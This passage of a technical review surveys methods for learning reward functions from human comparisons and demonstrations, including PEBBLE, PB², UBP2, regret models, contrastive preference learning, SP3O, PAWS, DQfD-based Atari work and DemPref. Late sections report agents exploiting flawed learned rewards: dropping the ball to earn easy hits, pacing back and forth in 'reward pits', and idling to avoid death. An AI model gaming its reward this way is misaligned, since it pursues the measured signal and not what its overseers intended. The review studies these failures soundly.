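A rater can only compare what the agent has done. An untrained Ant mostly twitches, so the reward model learns from a narrow, uninformative set of comparisons, and the policy then trains on the rewards that model predicts. If no clip shows anything close to the goal, even a perfect rater can't guide the agent towards it. On some Atari games where random play almost never gets far, Ibarz and colleagues made progress only by adding demonstrations.

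The problem can return later in training. Once an agent scores well under the current reward model, its clips all show much the same behaviour, so the rater never learns that the agent could do something better.

*PEBBLE* (2021) handles the early stage by having the agent explore without feedback. During this period, the agent receives an artificial reward of roughly $-\log p(s)$, where $p(s)$ is the probability that it visits state $s$, so rare states earn more than common ones. The program estimates how rare a state is from its distance to the nearest states the agent has already visited.

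In its experiments, PEBBLE used 400 to 1,400 comparisons, while a version of the 2017 method rebuilt with PPO, a newer policy gradient algorithm, used 1,400 to 2,100 on the same tasks. Some of this reduction comes from reusing old experience with recalculated rewards. In an ablation on a four-legged robot, the recalculation improved performance considerably, and exploring first improved it further. The researchers also taught the Hopper to backflip with 50 human comparisons, against 900 in 2017. Different people gave the feedback and judged the flips by eye in the two studies, so the 18-to-1 ratio is only a rough guide, but the reduction is large.

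### Training several agents at once

PB², a method by Driss and colleagues, addresses the later problem, in which the agent's clips become too alike. It trains three agents that share a reward model. One of them, the anchor, only maximises the learned reward. The other two also get a bonus for being recognisably different, so that the rater can compare clips of distinct behaviours.

A further network, the discriminator, looks at a state and guesses which agent visited it. Agent $i$ then receives

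$$\hat r(s,a) + \lambda \log q(i \mid s),$$

where $q(i \mid s)$ is the probability that the discriminator assigns to agent $i$ and $\lambda$ sets the strength of the bonus. The second term is largest when the discriminator is certain that the state belongs to this agent. An agent gets the bonus only while its total predicted reward is at least 90% of the anchor's, which stops it from being different at the expense of being any good. The program also switches the bonus off for a while after each update of the reward model, so that the agents can adapt to the new reward first.

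A maze experiment shows how this can help. After four comparisons, both PB² and QPA had wrongly learned to favour the upper left of the maze. QPA's single agent was still stuck there after 20 comparisons. In PB², one of the three agents had found a better route by the twelfth comparison. Comparing its clips with those of the other two taught the shared reward model to prefer that route, and all three agents were taking it by the sixteenth comparison.

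The average results are more mixed. With 20 comparisons, PB² earned 146 points in the maze and QPA earned 111, but with 8 comparisons PB² had the lowest average of the five methods tested. On an easier task, moving across an empty square to a corner, PB² scored much higher than QPA with four comparisons and slightly lower with ten. Each figure is an average of five runs that differed widely, so the smaller gaps are weak evidence that one method is better.

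PB² looks most useful when the rater is unreliable on close comparisons. On simulated walking and running tasks, it was no better than QPA overall with a perfect synthetic rater. Other tests used a synthetic rater that answered at random whenever the true total rewards of two clips were within 10% of each other. With this rater, on one task in which a two-legged robot learns to walk from 100 comparisons, PB² scored about 750, QPA about 400 and PEBBLE about 350. This fits the idea that clips from different agents are easier to tell apart. But the tests used no human raters, so they don't show whether people find these clips easier to judge.

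### Planning to find out more

The agents described so far learn a policy without learning how their environment works. In *UBP2*, the agent also learns a dynamics model, which predicts the next state from the current state and action. It can then simulate actions without taking them and seek out behaviour whose reward it is unsure about.

At each step the program samples 512 possible sequences of actions, repeatedly refines the best of them, and scores them by

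$$\sum_{t=0}^{H-1} \gamma^t \left(\hat r_t + \lambda_r \sigma^r_t + \lambda_d \sigma^d_t\right) + \gamma^H \left(\hat q_H + \lambda_q \sigma^q_H\right).$$

The agent scores each sequence of actions over a horizon $H$ of 7 or 11 steps, using the predicted reward $\hat r$ plus bonuses for uncertainty about the reward, $\sigma^r$, and the dynamics, $\sigma^d$. Beyond the horizon, it uses $\hat q$, an estimate of all later reward, plus a bonus for its uncertainty, $\sigma^q$. The agent takes the first action of the best sequence and then plans again. Once the comparisons run out, it stops planning and uses an ordinary learned policy.

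The main tests used ten tasks from Meta-World, a benchmark in which a simulated robot arm handles objects. The table gives the success rate averaged over all of training, so learning faster and performing better at the end both raise it. RUNE is an earlier method that gives a bonus for uncertainty about the reward but doesn't plan.

| Task | Comparisons | UBP2 | Planning without bonuses | RUNE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
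| Close a door | 500 | 97.8% | 95.6% | 91.5% |
| Press a coffee-machine button | 1,000 | 86.2% | 75.3% | 90.4% |
| Open a door | 2,000 | 70.7% | 61.5% | 41.7% |
| Open a drawer | 5,000 | 77.7% | 43.7% | 35.9% |
| Sweep an object into a hole | 5,000 | 36.4% | 1.1% | 35.5% |
| Use a hammer | 10,000 | 29.9% | 14.8% | 4.6% |

Across all ten tasks, UBP2 averaged 76.1%, while the three methods it was compared with averaged 60.8% to 62.6%. The advantage is largest on some of the harder tasks, where an agent that explores poorly wastes much of its feedback.

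Removing the bonus for uncertainty about the reward lowered the average only slightly, from 76.1% to 75.5%. Removing the bonus for uncertain dynamics lowered it to 69.8%, and turning off the rule for choosing clips, which favours high predicted reward as well as uncertainty, lowered it to 69.3%. These figures are rough because each variant had only five runs, but they suggest that the agent gained more from learning the dynamics and showing the rater promising behaviour than from exploring where the reward was uncertain.

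The number of comparisons current methods need depends heavily on the task. PB² used 4 to 20 for navigation, 100 to 250 for running and walking on two legs, and 1,000 for walking on four. The Meta-World tasks took 500 to 10,000. The contractors in 2017 took three to five seconds per comparison. At that pace, 100 comparisons would take a person 5 to 8 minutes, and 10,000 would take 8 to 14 hours. Driss and colleagues left Meta-World out of their tests because they considered budgets of 2,000 to 3,000 comparisons unrealistic for human raters. Their results and UBP2's come entirely from synthetic raters.

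Another way to reduce the number of comparisons is to avoid starting at random. Yang, Hsu and colleagues (2026), in *From Reward-Free Representations to Preferences*, first train on stored behaviour that has no reward labels, then use comparisons to search for a suitable policy and fine-tune it. Their method needed fewer comparisons than other methods that learn from stored data, but someone has to collect that data first.

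Planning also depends on a good dynamics model, which is harder to learn from images than from exact positions and speeds. In UBP2's experiments with images, planning still beat the methods without a dynamics model at making a two-legged robot walk, but those methods did better on Cheetah Run.

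## What form may the learned reward take?

Akrour's programs could learn only a weighted sum of features, and Wilson's learned only how close behaviour came to a target policy. Christiano and colleagues used no hand-coded features and let the reward be any function of the observation and action that their network could represent. Ibarz and colleagues' reward depended only on the Atari screens, and adding actions as an input did not improve it.

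The experiments did not need this much freedom. On the robot tasks, the true rewards were simple linear or quadratic functions of distances, positions and velocities, so someone who knew the right quantities could have written them as weighted sums. Atari was a harder test because the network had to learn from pixels which events mattered. The experiments therefore give better evidence that the method can do without hand-coded features than that it can learn very complicated goals.

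A flexible reward also needs more data. Yang and colleagues fitted a reward to comparisons on two tasks with a simulated walking robot and plotted its predictions against the true reward. The predictions bunched in the middle of the range, and the resulting policies did much worse than those given the true reward. Their own method brings back an old restriction by assuming that

$$\hat r(s,a) = B(s,a)^\top \psi,$$

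where $B$ is a list of features that a network has learned from unlabelled behaviour and $\psi$ is a list of weights. The weighted sum is the form that Abbeel and Ng used, but nobody has to choose the features by hand.

Four assumptions remain, however large the network is:

- Rewards add up without a discount, so the order of events within a clip makes no difference. Christiano and colleagues thought that inferring a person's discount rate would also have been reasonable.
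- The rater judges a clip by this sum, ignoring what is likely to happen after the clip ends.
- Memory is short. On Atari, the reward depends on four screens, or about a quarter of a second of play. It could not pay a courier only for the first visit to each house, unless the screen showed which houses the courier had already visited.
- One number per step is enough, so all clips fall into a single order. If a rater prefers A to B, B to C and C to A, the best the model can do is give all three the same total. Raters with opposed standards may need several rewards.

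### What comparisons determine

Even if all four assumptions hold, comparisons do not determine every property of the reward. For example, adding a constant $c$ to the reward at every step does not change any comparison between clips of equal length.

The constant can still reverse the agent's behaviour. Knox and colleagues give the example of a grid on which the agent loses 1 point per step until it reaches a goal. A three-step route earns −3 and a ten-step route earns −10, so the agent should take the shorter route. If 2 points are added to the reward for every step, the routes earn +3 and +10, and the best policy is to avoid the goal for ever.

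Removing early endings, as Christiano and colleagues did, avoids the problem. *Learning Optimal Advantage from Preferences and Mistaking it for Reward* (Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues, 2023) instead lets clips run past the end of an episode, with zero reward for each extra step. A three-step clip that reaches the goal on its first step then gains only $c$ from the constant, while a three-step clip in which the episode doesn't end gains $3c$. The constant no longer cancels, so comparisons can help determine it. In the 2022 experiments on grids where episodes could end early, the summed-reward model performed very badly without a fix for this problem, whether people or a program gave the comparisons.

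The scale of the reward depends on how random the rater's choices are. Under the Bradley–Terry model, a rater who picks the better clip 73% of the time implies a gap of 1 between the clips' total rewards, and one who picks it 88% of the time implies a gap of 2. A careful rater and a hurried one with the same goal would therefore produce rewards of different sizes. A synthetic rater that never errs sets no scale, because larger rewards always fit its answers slightly better and only regularisation limits their size. The scale doesn't affect the best policy when the learned reward is the only one, but it would matter if a designer combined the learned reward with another term, such as a penalty for using energy.

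Relative sizes are a more serious problem. Ibarz and colleagues point out that a rater gives the same answer when comparing rewards of 10 and 11 as when comparing 10 and 100. If three clips have true totals of 10, 11 and 100 and the rater never errs, learned totals of 0, 2 and 4 reproduce every answer, even though they make the step from 11 to 100 the same size as the step from 10 to 11.

Clips with intermediate totals help. Suppose the rater also compares clips worth 20, 30 and so on up to 90, and training again leaves a gap of about 2 between neighbours. The learned totals are now 2 for the clip worth 11 and 20 for the clip worth 100. The learned gap between these two clips is nine times the gap between the clips worth 10 and 11, which is closer to the correct ratio of 89 but still far too small.

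Comparing clips that contain several events can give more information about the relative sizes of rewards, because the model adds up the rewards in each clip. If people prefer one large event to nine small ones, but prefer eleven small ones to the large one, the large event's reward must be between nine and eleven times a small event's, with both measured relative to an uneventful step. This works only if the agent produces such clips and the program pairs them.

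The relative sizes of rewards matter when the agent has to weigh one outcome against another. In an example from Knox and colleagues, the agent can play safe and get 0, or take a gamble with equal chances of winning a prize and losing 10. If the prize is 11, the gamble gains half a point on average, and if the prize is 9, it loses half a point. A rater who always picks the higher reward will rank winning above playing safe, and playing safe above losing, in both cases. The comparisons are therefore the same, even though the best policy is to gamble when the prize is 11 and play safe when it is 9.

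Ibarz and colleagues ran into this problem in Seaquest, a game about a submarine that shoots enemies and rescues divers. The comparisons did not capture how much more it was worth to surface with a full load of divers than to shoot enemies. An agent trained with demonstrations and synthetic comparisons scored about 500, while one trained with demonstrations and the true reward scored 12,400. The comparisons were not the only cause, because the researchers had also replaced the end of the game with a small penalty, which an agent that never surfaced could make up for by using the extra time to shoot.

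A reward model can also miss fine distinctions without harming the agent's play. In Enduro, similar clips often differed by a single point, and the reward model failed to predict many of these comparisons. But it learned the important events, such as crashes, and the agent played well.

### Do people judge by the sum?

Knox and colleagues reject the second assumption. They propose that people judge a clip by its regret, which measures how far the behaviour falls short of the best possible. Write $V^*(s)$ for the total reward that the best policy would earn from state $s$ onwards. If actions have predictable results, the regret of a clip that starts in $s_0$ and ends in $s_k$ is

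$$\text{regret}(\sigma) = V^*(s_0) - \Big(\sum_t r_t + V^*(s_k)\Big).$$

The first term is what the agent could have earned from the start of the clip. The bracket contains what it earned during the clip, plus the most it can still earn afterwards. The probability of preferring a clip follows the same formula as before, with negative regret in place of summed reward.

The grid with a reward of −1 per step shows the difference. Two clips start $d$ steps from the goal. The agent takes two steps towards the goal in the first clip and two steps away from it in the second. Both clips have a summed reward of −2, so the usual summed-reward model predicts that people are equally likely to choose either one. The regret is $-d - (-2 - (d-2)) = 0$ for the first clip and $-d - (-2 - (d+2)) = 4$ for the second. Most people would surely prefer the first clip, as the regret model predicts. The summed-reward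 model can also favour the wrong clip. It ranks a clip of a car speeding towards a wall that it hasn't yet hit above a clip of a car that escapes a crash with a scrape, because only the second car has lost any reward so far.

Knox and colleagues tested both accounts on people recruited through Amazon's Mechanical Turk. The subjects steered a delivery van across a 10-by-10 grid. Reaching the destination earned \$50, hitting a sheep lost \$50, and each move cost a dollar or two. The subjects learned these amounts by playing, then each compared 40 to 50 pairs of clips. After removing people who had misunderstood the task, the researchers had 1,812 comparisons from 50 people.

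On comparisons held out from fitting, the average loss was 0.57 for regret and 0.62 for summed reward, against 0.69 for guessing. These losses correspond to typical probabilities of about 57% and 54% for the person's actual answer. Regret fits better, but neither model predicts individual answers well, partly because a tie has a loss of at least 0.69 under any model. In a more direct test, among pairs with the same difference in summed reward, people still tended to prefer the clip that left the van better placed, with a rank correlation of at least 0.3.

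The advantage was smaller in training. With about 180 comparisons or more, both models always led to nearly optimal policies. With between about 18 and 90, the regret model did so more often. The researchers had collected some of the comparisons solely to help the summed-reward model. Without them, it did worse than acting at random. All the human evidence comes from one small task whose rewards the subjects had been taught, so it is better evidence of how people apply a known standard in a simple setting than of how they would judge a backflip.

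The Enduro result from 2017 fits the regret account too. Raters favoured progress towards overtaking before the agent had passed any cars, as they would if they were thinking about what came next. But they may have valued progress for its own sake, which a sum of rewards can express.

Knox and colleagues (2023) offer an explanation for why the usual method works at all if people do judge by regret. Regret is also a sum over steps, because each action has an advantage, which is the reward it gains or loses compared with the best action in that state. A network fitted to regret-based comparisons therefore learns the advantage function, even if its designers call the output a reward. The best action in every state has an advantage of 0 and all worse actions have negative ones, so an agent that collects advantages as rewards can total at most 0, and only by always taking a best action. Mistaking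 advantages for rewards therefore leaves the best policy unchanged. It also speeds up learning, because the immediate reward already shows which action is best.

This argument requires the highest advantage in each state to be exactly 0, and a fitted network only approximates that. The agent will never finish if the learned scores let it gain points by going round in a circle, and it will always finish if every circle loses points. In 1,080 runs on small grids, Knox and colleagues compared treating the scores as rewards with simply taking the highest-scoring action. Performance differed in 75 runs, and the sign of the best circle's total score correctly predicted the better approach in 73 of them. The summed-reward assumption can therefore be wrong without ruining the result, but how episodes end needs care.

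The regret account also has a weakness, because it requires the rater to know what the best behaviour would be. In *SP3O*, Assmus, Zhang and Ying (2026) suggest a less demanding model, in which the rater adds the reward in the clip to an estimate of how well the agent will do afterwards if it carries on in the same way. The rater therefore needs to understand only the policy on the screen. Unlike regret, this total doesn't subtract the value of the starting position, so an agent that begins in a good place gets credit for it.

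How people judge also depends on what they are told to do. In *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF*, Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and colleagues (2025) tried to get raters to judge clips according to one of two preference models, summed reward or regret. Showing raters the relevant quantity for each clip worked for both models, but this requires already knowing the true reward. Training raters to apply one of the models also worked for both. Rewording the question had a significant effect only in some cases. In a follow-up, raters trained on one task moved to a new one, where their answers failed to fit one of the models, perhaps because they were tired.

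Christiano and colleagues had done something similar without presenting it as a way to fit the model. They told contractors to judge only the events they could see in the clip, which is close to asking them to judge clips by summed reward. Knox's subjects received no such instruction, so the findings of both experiments may be correct for their own raters.

### Rewards with a longer memory

For tasks in which the current observation doesn't tell the whole story, Christiano and colleagues suggested a recurrent network, which carries information forward from step to step. The reward can then depend on everything the agent has observed so far. They did not test this, but other researchers have since built such models. One of them, the Preference Transformer by Kim and colleagues (2023), uses a transformer, a network that relates every part of a sequence to the others. As Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues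 describe it, the model scores a clip by a weighted sum,

$$\sum_t w_t\, \hat r_t,$$

in which each reward $\hat r_t$ may depend on earlier steps and the weight $w_t$ sets how much that step counts. This loosens two assumptions at once, since rewards no longer depend only on the present and steps no longer count equally.

If the reward model has a longer memory, the policy needs a memory too, or it can't predict which actions will be rewarded. The length of the clips shown to the rater also limits what the reward model can learn. If a clip lasts two seconds, the rater can't respond to something that happened a minute before it began, however much history the network could store.

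### Learning without a reward model

If people's choices reflect the advantage of each action, a program may not need a reward at all. Hejna, Rafailov and colleagues (2023), in *Contrastive Preference Learning*, fit the policy directly to the comparisons. They use a version of reinforcement learning that gives the agent a bonus, of strength $\alpha$, for keeping some randomness in its actions. In this setting, the best policy $\pi^*$ and the advantage $A^*$ determine each other:

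$$A^*(s,a) = \alpha \log \pi^*(a \mid s).$$

The method replaces the advantage in the regret model with $\alpha \log \pi(a_t \mid s_t)$, so a clip's score is the discounted sum of this term over its steps. Training raises the score of the preferred clip relative to the other.

Suppose two clips have two steps each, with $\alpha = 1$ and no discount. The policy gives probabilities of 0.5 and 0.4 to the actions in the first clip, and 0.2 and 0.5 to those in the second. The products are 0.2 and 0.1, so the predicted probability that the rater prefers the first clip is $0.2/(0.2+0.1)$, or about 67%. If the rater prefers it, training makes its actions more likely and the other clip's less likely, without the agent having to maximise a reward by trial and error.

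This also removes the problem of the added constant, because the probabilities of all actions in a state must sum to 1, and adding a constant to their logarithms would change that sum. In Meta-World tests with image input, the method matched earlier methods that used reinforcement learning, while running 1.6 times faster with a quarter of the parameters. With more comparisons per clip, it beat them on five of six tasks. But many policies still fit a limited set of comparisons equally well, including some that favour actions nobody has judged. Hejna and colleagues therefore multiply the rejected clip's score by a factor below 1 in the loss, which favours policies that make the recorded actions likely.

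SP3O still learns by trial and error, but it takes its learning signal directly from the raters. The current policy produces clips, and several raters compare each pair. If 40 out of 50 prefer the first clip, the estimated difference in value is $\log(40/10)$, or about 1.4. The program then makes the actions in the preferred clip more likely, in proportion to this difference, but limits how much the policy can change in one update.

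Because the rater has to guess what happens after each clip, the length $L$ of the clips matters. For a budget of $N$ steps of viewing per update, Assmus and colleagues prove that, with probability $1-\delta$, the error in estimating the policy's value is at most

$$\frac{1}{1-\gamma}\sqrt{\frac{L\log(2/\delta)}{N}} + \gamma^{L-1}\nu,$$

where $\nu$ is the largest possible error in the rater's guess. Longer clips shrink the second term, because the guess concerns a more distant and more heavily discounted future. They enlarge the first, because the same viewing budget covers fewer clips. In tests on a running robot, the best length did grow with the budget.

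In all three robot environments, SP3O with at least one clip length beat the other methods at the longest episodes tested. None of those methods used a reward model either, so the experiment doesn't show that leaving one out improves performance. SP3O also used far more feedback than earlier work. With episodes of 1,000 steps and clips of 50, it viewed 900 pairs per update. At 50 simulated answers per pair and 100 updates, that works out at 4.5 million answers, compared with 5,500 for an Atari game in 2017. Assmus and colleagues accept that their method suits only cases where feedback is easy to obtain.

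A third method keeps a learned score but uses it differently. Taranovic, Celik and colleagues (2026), in *PAWS*, start from the fact that a comparison constrains only the totals of the clips. Five steps worth 1 each and a single step worth 5 give the same total, so the score of any one step may be arbitrary, yet ordinary reinforcement learning relies on it. PAWS learns an advantage function from comparisons but uses only its total over a whole clip, $A(\tau)$. It then trains the policy to imitate recorded clips, giving each one a weight proportional to

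$$\exp\big(A(\tau)/\lambda\big).$$

With $\lambda = 1$, a clip with a total of 2 counts about 7.4 times as much as one with a total of 0. A small $\lambda$ concentrates training on a few excellent clips, while a large one gives good and bad clips almost equal weight. PAWS did better than established methods on simulated walking and object-handling tasks, where a program with access to the true standard gave the comparisons. However, PAWS gives every action in a clip the same weight, so a clumsy move in a good clip counts as much as the move that made it good.

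Taranovic and colleagues argue that methods which fit the policy directly, such as contrastive preference learning, do badly when comparisons are scarce, because they have no separate model to capture how different steps relate. A reward model can also score new behaviour without asking people further questions, an advantage that SP3O lacks.

An explicit reward can also help explain failures. Ibarz and colleagues plotted learned rewards against game scores and found that the rewards learned from human comparisons matched the scores poorly in Pong and Breakout. The raters had cared more about hitting the ball than about scoring points, so it was sometimes worth dropping the ball to get an easy hit after the restart. Without a reward model, the researchers could still have watched the agent drop the ball, but they would have had no separate score to show whether the goal or the training was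 at fault. Hejna and colleagues prove that a policy learned by contrastive preference learning is always optimal for some reward function, but the program never computes that function, so nobody can plot it.

Learning an advantage function or a policy instead of a reward may also make the result harder to reuse. A true reward for reaching a goal remains correct if someone moves a wall, and a new agent can train on it. An advantage function or a policy depends on the old layout and may send the agent into the wall. The benefit of an explicit reward is smaller if people judge by regret, because the network called a reward model has then learned advantages too. Even in an unchanged game, a finished reward model may not be safe to reuse. When Ibarz and colleagues trained new agents on frozen reward models, the agents did much worse in three of the nine games.

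## How are demonstrations added, and when do they help?

An agent that starts from scratch fails at some tasks. In the Atari game Montezuma's Revenge, for example, the player must avoid traps and collect keys in an underground maze, and random play almost never earns a point. Ibarz and colleagues added demonstrations partly to give raters better behavior to compare.

Ibarz and colleagues also wanted people to give the agent more information in the same time. A choice between two clips carries at most one bit, as Bıyık, Losey and colleagues (2020) point out in *Learning Reward Functions from Diverse Sources of Human Feedback*. At 750 comparisons an hour, the rate Ibarz and colleagues used in their calculations, a rater can provide at most 750 bits, and they put the real figure at a few hundred. Someone playing an Atari game chooses among 18 actions 15 times a second. Most of these choices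 are easy to predict from the previous one, but a few minutes of play can still contain more information than an hour of comparisons.

### Imitate first, then compare

The demonstrations came from an expert games tester. Hester, Vecerik and colleagues (2017) had already used them in *Deep Q-learning from Demonstrations*, where the agent also had access to the game's score. There were three to nine episodes for each game, or between 12 and 84 minutes of play. Training then went through these steps:

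1. The policy learned to imitate the demonstrations, without playing the game itself.
2. The imitating policy played, and a program cut 500 random pairs of clips from its play.
3. A rater compared the clips in each pair. In some experiments, the program also added automatic comparisons with the demonstrations.
4. The reward model trained on these comparisons.
5. The policy trained on the demonstrations again, this time with rewards from the reward model.
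6. The policy played 100,000 steps while the reward model stayed fixed. The rater compared clips from this play, and the reward model trained on all the comparisons collected so far. The program repeated this step 500 times, for a total of 50 million steps.

Acting, rating and fitting ran at the same time in the 2017 system, but here they ran one after another, which made human feedback slow to arrive. Contractors labelled a new batch about every six hours, by which time the agent had gone through some 12 rounds. At that pace, a full run would take about ten days.

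### What the agent learns from a demonstration

Ibarz and colleagues replaced the policy gradient methods of 2017 with Hester's algorithm, DQfD. It trains a network to estimate $Q(o,a)$, the total discounted reward that the agent can expect if it takes action $a$ after observation $o$ and plays as well as possible from then on. The agent takes the action with the highest estimate, apart from a small share of random actions. Training minimises

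$$J(Q) = J_{\text{TD}}(Q) + \lambda_2 J_E(Q) + \lambda_3 J_{L2}(Q).$$

The last term is the usual penalty on large network weights. The first term, the temporal-difference loss, makes the estimates consistent over time. It penalises the squared difference between $Q(o,a)$ and the reward that followed plus the discounted value of the best next action, $r + \gamma \max_{a'} Q(o',a')$. A second version covers three steps instead of one, so that a reward affects the values of earlier actions sooner.

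The middle term produces the imitation. If the demonstrator took action $a_E$, the loss is

$$J_E(Q) = \max_a \big[ Q(o,a) + l(a_E,a) \big] - Q(o,a_E),$$

where the margin $l$ is 0 for the demonstrator's action and 1 for every other action. Suppose the network gives the demonstrator's action a value of 2 and the best alternative a value of 2.5. The loss is then $3.5 - 2 = 1.5$. It reaches zero only when the demonstrator's action is worth at least 1 more than every alternative.

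Neither the temporal-difference loss nor the margin loss would be enough alone. A recording shows only one action at each moment, so the network has no data on the others and may give them any value. The temporal-difference loss takes the maximum over all actions, so it can pick an arbitrarily high value and spread it to earlier moments. When Hester and colleagues removed the margin loss, their agent started much lower and improved more slowly in both games they tested. The margin loss alone would leave the values at successive moments unrelated, and reinforcement learning could not build on them.

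This is also why the policy trains on the demonstrations twice. During the first round, the reward model is untrained and returns small random numbers, so the temporal-difference loss is mostly noise. The margin loss still trains the policy to imitate the demonstrations well enough to produce useful clips. Once the reward model has trained on those clips, the second round can give the policy values that reflect the rater's preferences.

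The demonstrations stay in the agent's memory throughout training. The program samples them more often than the agent's own experience and continues to apply the margin loss to them. Each time the program draws a batch from memory, it recalculates the rewards with the current reward model, as PEBBLE later did.

The automatic comparisons in step 3 assume that the demonstrator plays better than the imitator. For each pair of clips, A and B, that the rater has compared, the program picks two random clips from the demonstrations and records that the first is better than A and the second is better than B. This adds $2k$ comparisons for $k$ initial pairs, so 500 pairs produce 1,000 extra comparisons without further human rating. Some of the automatic comparisons must be wrong, because an expert spends many seconds walking between rooms and even a poor player occasionally scores.

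### Results on nine games

The study covered six of the Atari games used in 2017 and three that are especially hard to explore (Hero, Montezuma's Revenge and Private Eye). Ibarz and colleagues compared four set-ups: imitation alone, comparisons alone, both, and both plus automatic comparisons. They tested the set-ups that used comparisons with schedules of 6,800, 3,400, 1,700 and 1,133 comparisons. A synthetic rater gave most of the answers, and each result is an average of three runs.

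Published counts of the games in which the agent beat imitation differ because they refer to different conditions. With demonstrations and synthetic comparisons but no automatic ones, the agent won in eight games, all except Private Eye. In six games, it won under every condition. The abstract reports seven wins, which the discussion section links to about 1,000 comparisons.

However, imitation is a weak baseline, so the next table also compares the learned reward with stronger ones. The scores for the learned reward come from the set-up with 6,800 automatic comparisons. The scores for imitation and the true reward come from Hester and colleagues, who used the same demonstrations but slightly different training settings.

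| Game | Demonstrator's average (best) | Imitation alone | Demonstrations and learned reward | Demonstrations and true reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Montezuma's Revenge | 33,220 (34,900) | 576 | 3,000 | 4,640 |
| Private Eye | 72,415 (74,456) | 43,048 | 52,000 | 42,500 |
| Hero | 71,023 (99,320) | 5,903 | 35,000 | 106,000 |
| Qbert | 89,210 (99,450) | 5,134 | 14,000 | 21,800 |
| Enduro | 641 (803) | 135 | 1,200 | 1,930 |
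| Pong | −8 (0) | −20 | 19 | 11 |
| Breakout | 38 (79) | 3.5 | 85 | 310 |

Demonstrations made the biggest difference in Hero, Montezuma's Revenge, Private Eye and Qbert. With comparisons alone, the agent made no progress in Montezuma's Revenge or Private Eye, and extra comparisons didn't help in Hero. In Qbert, an agent with demonstrations and about 1,100 comparisons did better than one with 6,800 comparisons and no demonstrations. A fifth of the demonstrations, typically a single episode, was enough for a large improvement, and half worked about as well as the full set.

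Even so, the agent scored less than a tenth of the demonstrator's average in Montezuma's Revenge. The learned reward can explain only a small part of this shortfall, since an agent with the same demonstrations and the true reward scored just 4,640. In Hero, by contrast, the agent with the true reward outscored the best demonstration, while the agent with the learned reward scored only about a third as much as the agent with the true reward.

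Part of the trouble is that these recordings are hard to copy. Hester and colleagues found that in most games the network couldn't predict all of the demonstrator's actions, even in the recordings it had trained on. They suggest that people rely on information missing from the four screens the agent receives as input. Imitation can also be fragile. When Ibarz and colleagues blanked out the score slightly differently in the recordings than in the agent's own screens, the agent's scores fell to zero in the games that depend most on demonstrations.

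Automatic comparisons made a large difference in Private Eye. Ordinary comparisons hurt performance badly there, perhaps because points are so rare that most pairs of clips contain none and are tied. With automatic comparisons, the agent scored 52,000, more than it did with the true reward. These comparisons in effect reward the agent for being where the expert went, which seems to guide it better in this game than the occasional points do. Automatic comparisons also helped in Hero and Montezuma's Revenge.

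Ibarz and colleagues report that demonstrations typically halved the human time needed to reach a given level of performance. The full schedule of 6,800 comparisons takes about nine hours at 750 an hour, whereas the longest set of recordings took less than an hour and a half. These figures exclude the time the tester had spent getting good at the games.

### When the demonstrator is worse than the agent

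In Enduro, the demonstrator averaged 641 points. An agent that learned from 6,800 synthetic comparisons without demonstrations scored 1,600, and adding demonstrations and automatic comparisons reduced this to 1,200. Extra comparisons raised the score only when there were no demonstrations. Demonstrations probably lower the score because the margin loss keeps pushing the agent towards the demonstrator's actions long after the agent has learned to drive better. They also lowered the score, from 2,200 to 1,930, when Hester and colleagues trained an agent on the true reward rather than a learned one.

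As a remedy, Ibarz and colleagues tried phasing out the margin loss during training. Enduro scores rose, but scores in Montezuma's Revenge and Private Eye fell as the loss faded, so the agent still needed the expert's demonstrations in those two games. The right setting for the loss depends on whether the demonstrator is better than the agent, which a designer without access to the true reward may not know.

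Weak demonstrations caused a different problem in Breakout. Good players break through one side of the wall so that the ball bounces around behind it and destroys many bricks. The demonstrator never did this, but the automatic comparisons still trained the reward model to prefer the demonstrator's play, and performance suffered. Demonstrations did no harm in Breakout when the agent learned from the true reward, where Hester's agent scored 308 with them and about 275 without.

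The need for demonstrations also depends on the learning algorithm. With synthetic comparisons and no demonstrations, the 2017 agent scored nothing in Enduro, while the DQN-based agent of Ibarz and colleagues scored 1,600. The 2017 agent did better in BeamRider, scoring 10,000 points to the DQN-based agent's 3,000. A failure to explore in one experiment therefore doesn't prove that the task requires demonstrations, although no version of the method made progress in Montezuma's Revenge without them.

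### When raters try to steer the agent

Ibarz and colleagues expected people to be better raters than a program in games that are hard to explore, because people can favour progress before it earns points, as human raters did in Enduro in 2017. The contractors were supposed to judge only the outcome visible in the clips, but their answers show that they also tried to encourage promising behaviour.

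The agent trained on human comparisons beat the one trained on synthetic comparisons only in BeamRider, probably because the raters' hints were useful there. In most games the two performed about equally, but human comparisons gave clearly worse results in Pong, Breakout and Montezuma's Revenge. In Pong and Breakout, this was partly because the raters favored hitting the ball, which sometimes gave the agent a reason to drop it. In Montezuma's Revenge, the raters marked down clips in which the explorer died, although the game doesn't deduct points for dying, and the agent learned to stay alive by doing very little. This was only one of the causes, since that game is also unusually sensitive to wrong answers.

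Encouragement created what Ibarz and colleagues call "reward pits", places where the agent repeats a fruitless behaviour. Suppose raters favour clips in which the explorer approaches a door, but don't much mind when it walks away. The reward model then gives points for each approach and deducts few or none for each retreat, so walking back and forth earns more than going through the door. To avoid this, raters would have to penalise every retreat as strongly as they reward every approach, which is hard to do when comparing two-second clips.

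A demonstration can guide exploration without this risk because it shows the whole route without attaching a separate reward to each step. The comparison between human and synthetic raters is less certain than the demonstration results because each human result comes from a single run, but raters had similar trouble in three games.

### Demonstrations as a first guess about the reward

In the Atari study, demonstrations mainly taught the policy what to do. *Learning Reward Functions by Integrating Human Demonstrations and Preferences* (Palan, Landolfi and colleagues, 2019) instead uses them to narrow down the possible reward functions. Its method, DemPref, is meant for physical robots, for which thousands of comparisons would be impractical. DemPref assumes that the reward of a trajectory $\xi$ is a weighted sum of known features, $w \cdot \Phi(\xi)$, such as the gripper's distance from its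 target and its height above the table. Christiano and colleagues had dropped this restriction.

DemPref starts with all weight vectors of length at most 1 equally likely. After $n$ demonstrations, the probability of each becomes

$$P(w \mid \xi_1,\dots,\xi_n) \propto \exp\Big(\beta \sum_{i=1}^n w \cdot \Phi(\xi_i)\Big),$$

so weights that give the demonstrations a high reward become more likely. The constant $\beta$ expresses how much to trust the demonstrator. At $\beta = 0$, the demonstrations change nothing.

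The program then generates pairs of trajectories and asks the person to choose one from each. It looks for pairs on which the likely weights are evenly divided, so that either answer would rule out many of them. If nearly all of the likely weights scored the first trajectory higher, the expected answer would rule out very few. In simulation, one demonstration and ten questions brought the estimated weights as close to the truth as 20 to 35 questions without a demonstration, depending on the task.

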